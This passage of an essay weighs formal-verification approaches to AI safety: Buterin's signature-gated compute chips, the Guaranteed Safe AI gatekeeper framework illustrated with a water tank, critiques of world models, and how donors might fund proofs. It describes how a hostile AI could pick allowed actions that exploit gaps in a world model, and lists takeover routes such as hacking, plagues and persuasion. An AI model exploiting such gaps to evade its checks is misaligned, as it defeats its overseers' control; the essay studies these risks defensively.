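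Buterin proposes a simpler device of this kind in *d/acc*. Industrial AI hardware would carry a trusted chip that lets it run only if it receives three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them unconnected to the military. The signatures would work for all devices or none, so nobody could exempt an ally. He would use this only if legal liability for damage proved too weak. The aim would be to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency.

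Engineers could prove that the chip's program never runs for more than a week without valid signatures, but not that nobody has opened and rewired the chip, so Buterin also suggests random inspections. He considers the scheme temporary because what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

In 2024, David Dalrymple and 16 colleagues, including Tegmark, Omohundro, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set out a more general, three-part framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model.

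A water tank shows how the parts work together. The tank holds 100 units and must never fall below 20. Every hour, an AI decides how much water *u* to pump in, up to 20 units. The world model says that the town uses some amount *d* between 3 and 9 units per hour. If the current level is *L*, the specification requires:

*for every d from 3 to 9: 20 ≤ L + u − d ≤ 100.*

The worst cases are *d* = 9 for a low tank and *d* = 3 for a full one, so the condition becomes *29 ≤ L + u ≤ 103*. When the tank is at 90, a gatekeeper program accepts a proposal to pump in 12 units and rejects 15. Every level from 20 to 100 has at least one pump setting that passes, so the program never gets stuck. By induction, the tank stays within its limits for as long as the tank model is right, whatever the AI proposes.

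A hostile AI can still choose among the settings that pass. It might switch the pump on and off in the pattern that wears it out fastest while keeping the water level within its limits. The gatekeeper would accept this because the world model doesn't include wear. An honest controller would rarely hit on such a pattern by accident, but a hostile one would look for it, so the quality of the world model matters more when the AI is hostile. The same is true of bugs in a proof checker.

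Guarantees may also be probabilistic, and the risk they allow adds up over time and across systems. If a proof limits the chance that a tank overflows to one in a million per hour, the limit for a year is about 0.9 percent. A water company with 1,000 such tanks might then have about nine overflows a year without contradicting the proof.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed this approach with £59 million for its Safeguarded AI program, which Dalrymple designed. The central idea is to use such a gatekeeper for critical systems, with advanced AI helping experts build the world models and proofs.

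### Models that nobody has

Andrew Dickson challenged these proposals in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He objects to promises about the physical world, where he thinks proofs can at best cover rough approximations of what happens over short periods. He argues that the AI threats people fear most involve systems that are too complex to model and whose starting states nobody can measure precisely enough. He adds that anyone relying on a proof about a physical object would have to keep inspecting it.

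Chlipala could argue that a proof about software excludes attacks nobody has listed, because the model of the machine describes what every possible input does. Nobody has a comparable model for the DNA machine. Engineers could prove that it never makes a sequence from a fixed list of known viruses, but to prove that it never makes anything harmful, they would need a model that predicts what any sequence will do in a human body.

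Measurement error limits how long a guarantee lasts. Suppose the uncertainty about an object's position starts at 1 centimeter and doubles every minute. After ten minutes it is about 10 meters, and a proof that the object won't hit anything may no longer be possible, even if the model's physical laws are exactly right.

Supporters of guaranteed safety can reply that a model doesn't have to predict what will happen as long as it includes everything that could. The model of the water tank, for example, gives only a range for how much the town will use. But a wider range makes it harder to approve any action. If the town might use up to 30 units an hour, no setting of the pump is safe when the tank is at 20, because the pump can't deliver more than 20. In a complicated system, a model that includes enough possibilities to be safe may rule out most of the useful things an AI could do.

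Another reply is to make the world easier to model. In a comment on *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, Chlipala predicts growing "bubbles of deliberate legibility to AI", because complicated specifications will become too expensive. This is plausible for water systems, power grids and factories, which engineers already build to be predictable, but much less so for human bodies and public opinion.

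In *d/acc*, Buterin suggests that an AI could take over the world by hacking our computers, creating a super-plague, or persuading us to trust it or to distrust each other. Proofs about software address hacking directly. They could help against a plague only by securing the machines that an AI would use, and for that threat Buterin relies on clean air, early detection and fast vaccines. They offer almost no help against persuasion, since nobody has specified what counts as honest influence.

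Guaranteeing the safety of one power grid requires only a good model of that grid. Tegmark and Omohundro's full plan depends on much more than the general claim that proofs favor defenders. A hostile AI would look for the easiest route that no provable contract covers, so every dangerous machine would need a contract, including machines whose owners don't care about safety.

### Neutral tools and fast-spreading attacks

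A checker works the same way for an exploit as for a safety proof. d/acc can accommodate this neutrality because its supporters choose which products to build, but it is a bigger problem for gatekeepers. A government could use a gatekeeper to make sure that an AI guiding weapons hits only the targets on its list, and the proof would be valid whoever was on the list. Buterin argues in *d/acc* that central authorities are often the source of the risk, and that governments will by default exempt their own armed forces from safety rules. Tegmark and Omohundro's meta-contracts restrict who can change the rules, but somebody still has to write the first rules.

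Critics also point out that knowledge of how to attack spreads at least as fast as proofs do. In *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, von Hippel passes on a third-hand story from someone who sells vulnerabilities. In the story, when one seller's AI finds a new flaw, a dozen other sellers find it within a day or two, because they use the same models in much the same way. This fits the eleven reports of one online shop's flaw.

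Proofs are as easy to copy as exploits, but owners have to install the proved software, while an attacker needs nobody's cooperation. Von Hippel gives reasons why even willing owners are slow to do so. Medical devices need regulatory approval for updates, and some equipment has to keep working with devices from suppliers who have no reason to help. Some operators would rather endure continuous attacks than shut down to install a patch. He thinks AI might eventually help defenders more, but calls that prediction "clearly wrong at least for a while."

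Once a machine runs the proved software, though, the spread of attack knowledge no longer matters for whatever the proof covers. This is a good reason to install proved software early, but trailing-edge organizations that never install it get no benefit.

Buterin proposes to change that through legal liability. Besides the people who use, offer or develop AI, the owners of equipment that an AI takes over could be liable for the catastrophic harm it then causes. He calls this a very broad incentive to secure the world's infrastructure. Liability would probably work best on large suppliers, who can afford to replace their software. A small clinic would face a penalty for not securing its equipment even though it has no staff to do so, unless its suppliers or insurers did it for the clinic.

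### Three ways to spend money

Von Hippel wrote his essay because several philanthropic organizations had asked him how to fund formal methods before AI-enabled crime overwhelms the internet's infrastructure. He and Chlipala give different answers, so a donor with a limited budget has to choose between them or split the money.

Von Hippel proposes hardening existing code, with the long-term goal of writing formal specifications and proofs for every popular open-source project. He would also send teams of three or four specialists to companies and cities that apply for help, and pay to secure products whose makers have little incentive to secure them, such as industrial control systems and the software of small banks and hospitals. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* similarly argues for proving that flaws can't exist instead of racing to patch them, though Galois sells this kind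 of work.

The case for hardening requires only that proofs help in chosen places. Each proved library protects its users whether or not attackers are winning elsewhere, so a donor's main problem is choosing which libraries to prove. Voters tend to favor famous projects over the obscure ones that other software depends on. Buterin suggests in *d/acc* that jurors instead answer small questions, such as which of two components contributed more to a third. AI models would fill in the remaining comparisons, and the models that agree best with the jurors would get the most weight. He designed this for funding public goods in general, but it would also suit choosing what to prove.

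**Regenerate code with proofs.** Chlipala would rather have AI regularly rewrite all code to follow the latest best practices. He worries that people in a hurry will spend their effort on "hardening rickety conventional code bases" and miss the chance to improve how software gets made. Regular rewriting also disables exploits that are tied to one build. If an attacker needs 10 days to write such an exploit and the owner replaces the program every 30 days, the exploit is useful for at most 20 days. This benefit shrinks as AI writes exploits faster, because an attacker who needs only an hour can use the exploit for almost the whole month.

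The larger benefit has to come from the proofs, because unproved new code brings new flaws. According to *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, software that AI produces on demand is generally full of vulnerabilities, partly because the models learned from insecure code. AI that could reliably write code without vulnerabilities would give defenders an enormous advantage.

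Rewriting all software comes closest to needing the general claim, because proofs would have to be easy to produce and specifications available for nearly all software, and owners would have to switch. Von Hippel rejects a quick version in which donors pay a few San Francisco companies to generate proved replacements for popular programs, because nobody has written down much of what those programs must do. Regenerating a single component with a clear purpose, such as a file decoder, avoids most of these conditions.

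Von Hippel proposes an international fellowship, a school that teaches AI to formal-methods researchers, and an online course of two to three months for ordinary software engineers. He argues that banks and hospitals in Morocco, India and Mexico face the same attacks as those in the United States, so trained people should be there too. The course would have to teach students to recognize proofs that look impressive but establish little. Chlipala replied that he would bet on single American research groups training more well-prepared people than all AI-safety fellowships combined. He leads such a group himself.

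An invented example shows why training and hardening compete for money, and why the order matters. Suppose proving a library now costs $1 million, including $100,000 to pay people to work out the specification. A donor with $10 million can protect 10 libraries. If AI cuts the cost of the proof itself from $900,000 to $90,000 within a year, a donor who waits can protect 52 with the same money, but all of them stay exposed in the meantime. More than half of the new price is the specification, which AI hasn't made cheaper in this example.

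If reusable specifications, which von Hippel also wants to fund, halved that part of the cost, $10 million would protect 71 libraries instead of 52. Producing them would pay for itself within this budget if it cost less than about $2.6 million. The calculation favors hardening the few most exposed libraries now and spending much of the rest on specifications and on training people to judge them. If AI turned out to be good at working out specifications too, the case for training would be weaker.

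Von Hippel wants tools designed for a world in which proofs are easy to produce. These include verified compilers for every programming language, precise descriptions of what compiled code does on any chip, and programs that check the checkers. He would not fund improvements to methods whose main attraction is that they run without human help, since AI will supply that help.

The list also includes AI that speeds up fuzzing and the discovery of "gadgets", the code fragments used in return-oriented programming. Defenders can use a gadget finder to see how exposed a program is, but attackers can use it to build exploits. A commenter, Quinn, reported that a company called Forall R&D had received funding to investigate one of von Hippel's ideas, apparently the self-improving fuzzers, and got a negative result.

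The case for funding a verified compiler depends only on the modest claim, because attackers gain little from a compiler that makes no mistakes. Funding better fuzzers and gadget finders is a bet that defenders will use them sooner and more thoroughly than attackers. A donor who doesn't want to make that bet can choose not to fund them, though somebody else will probably build them.
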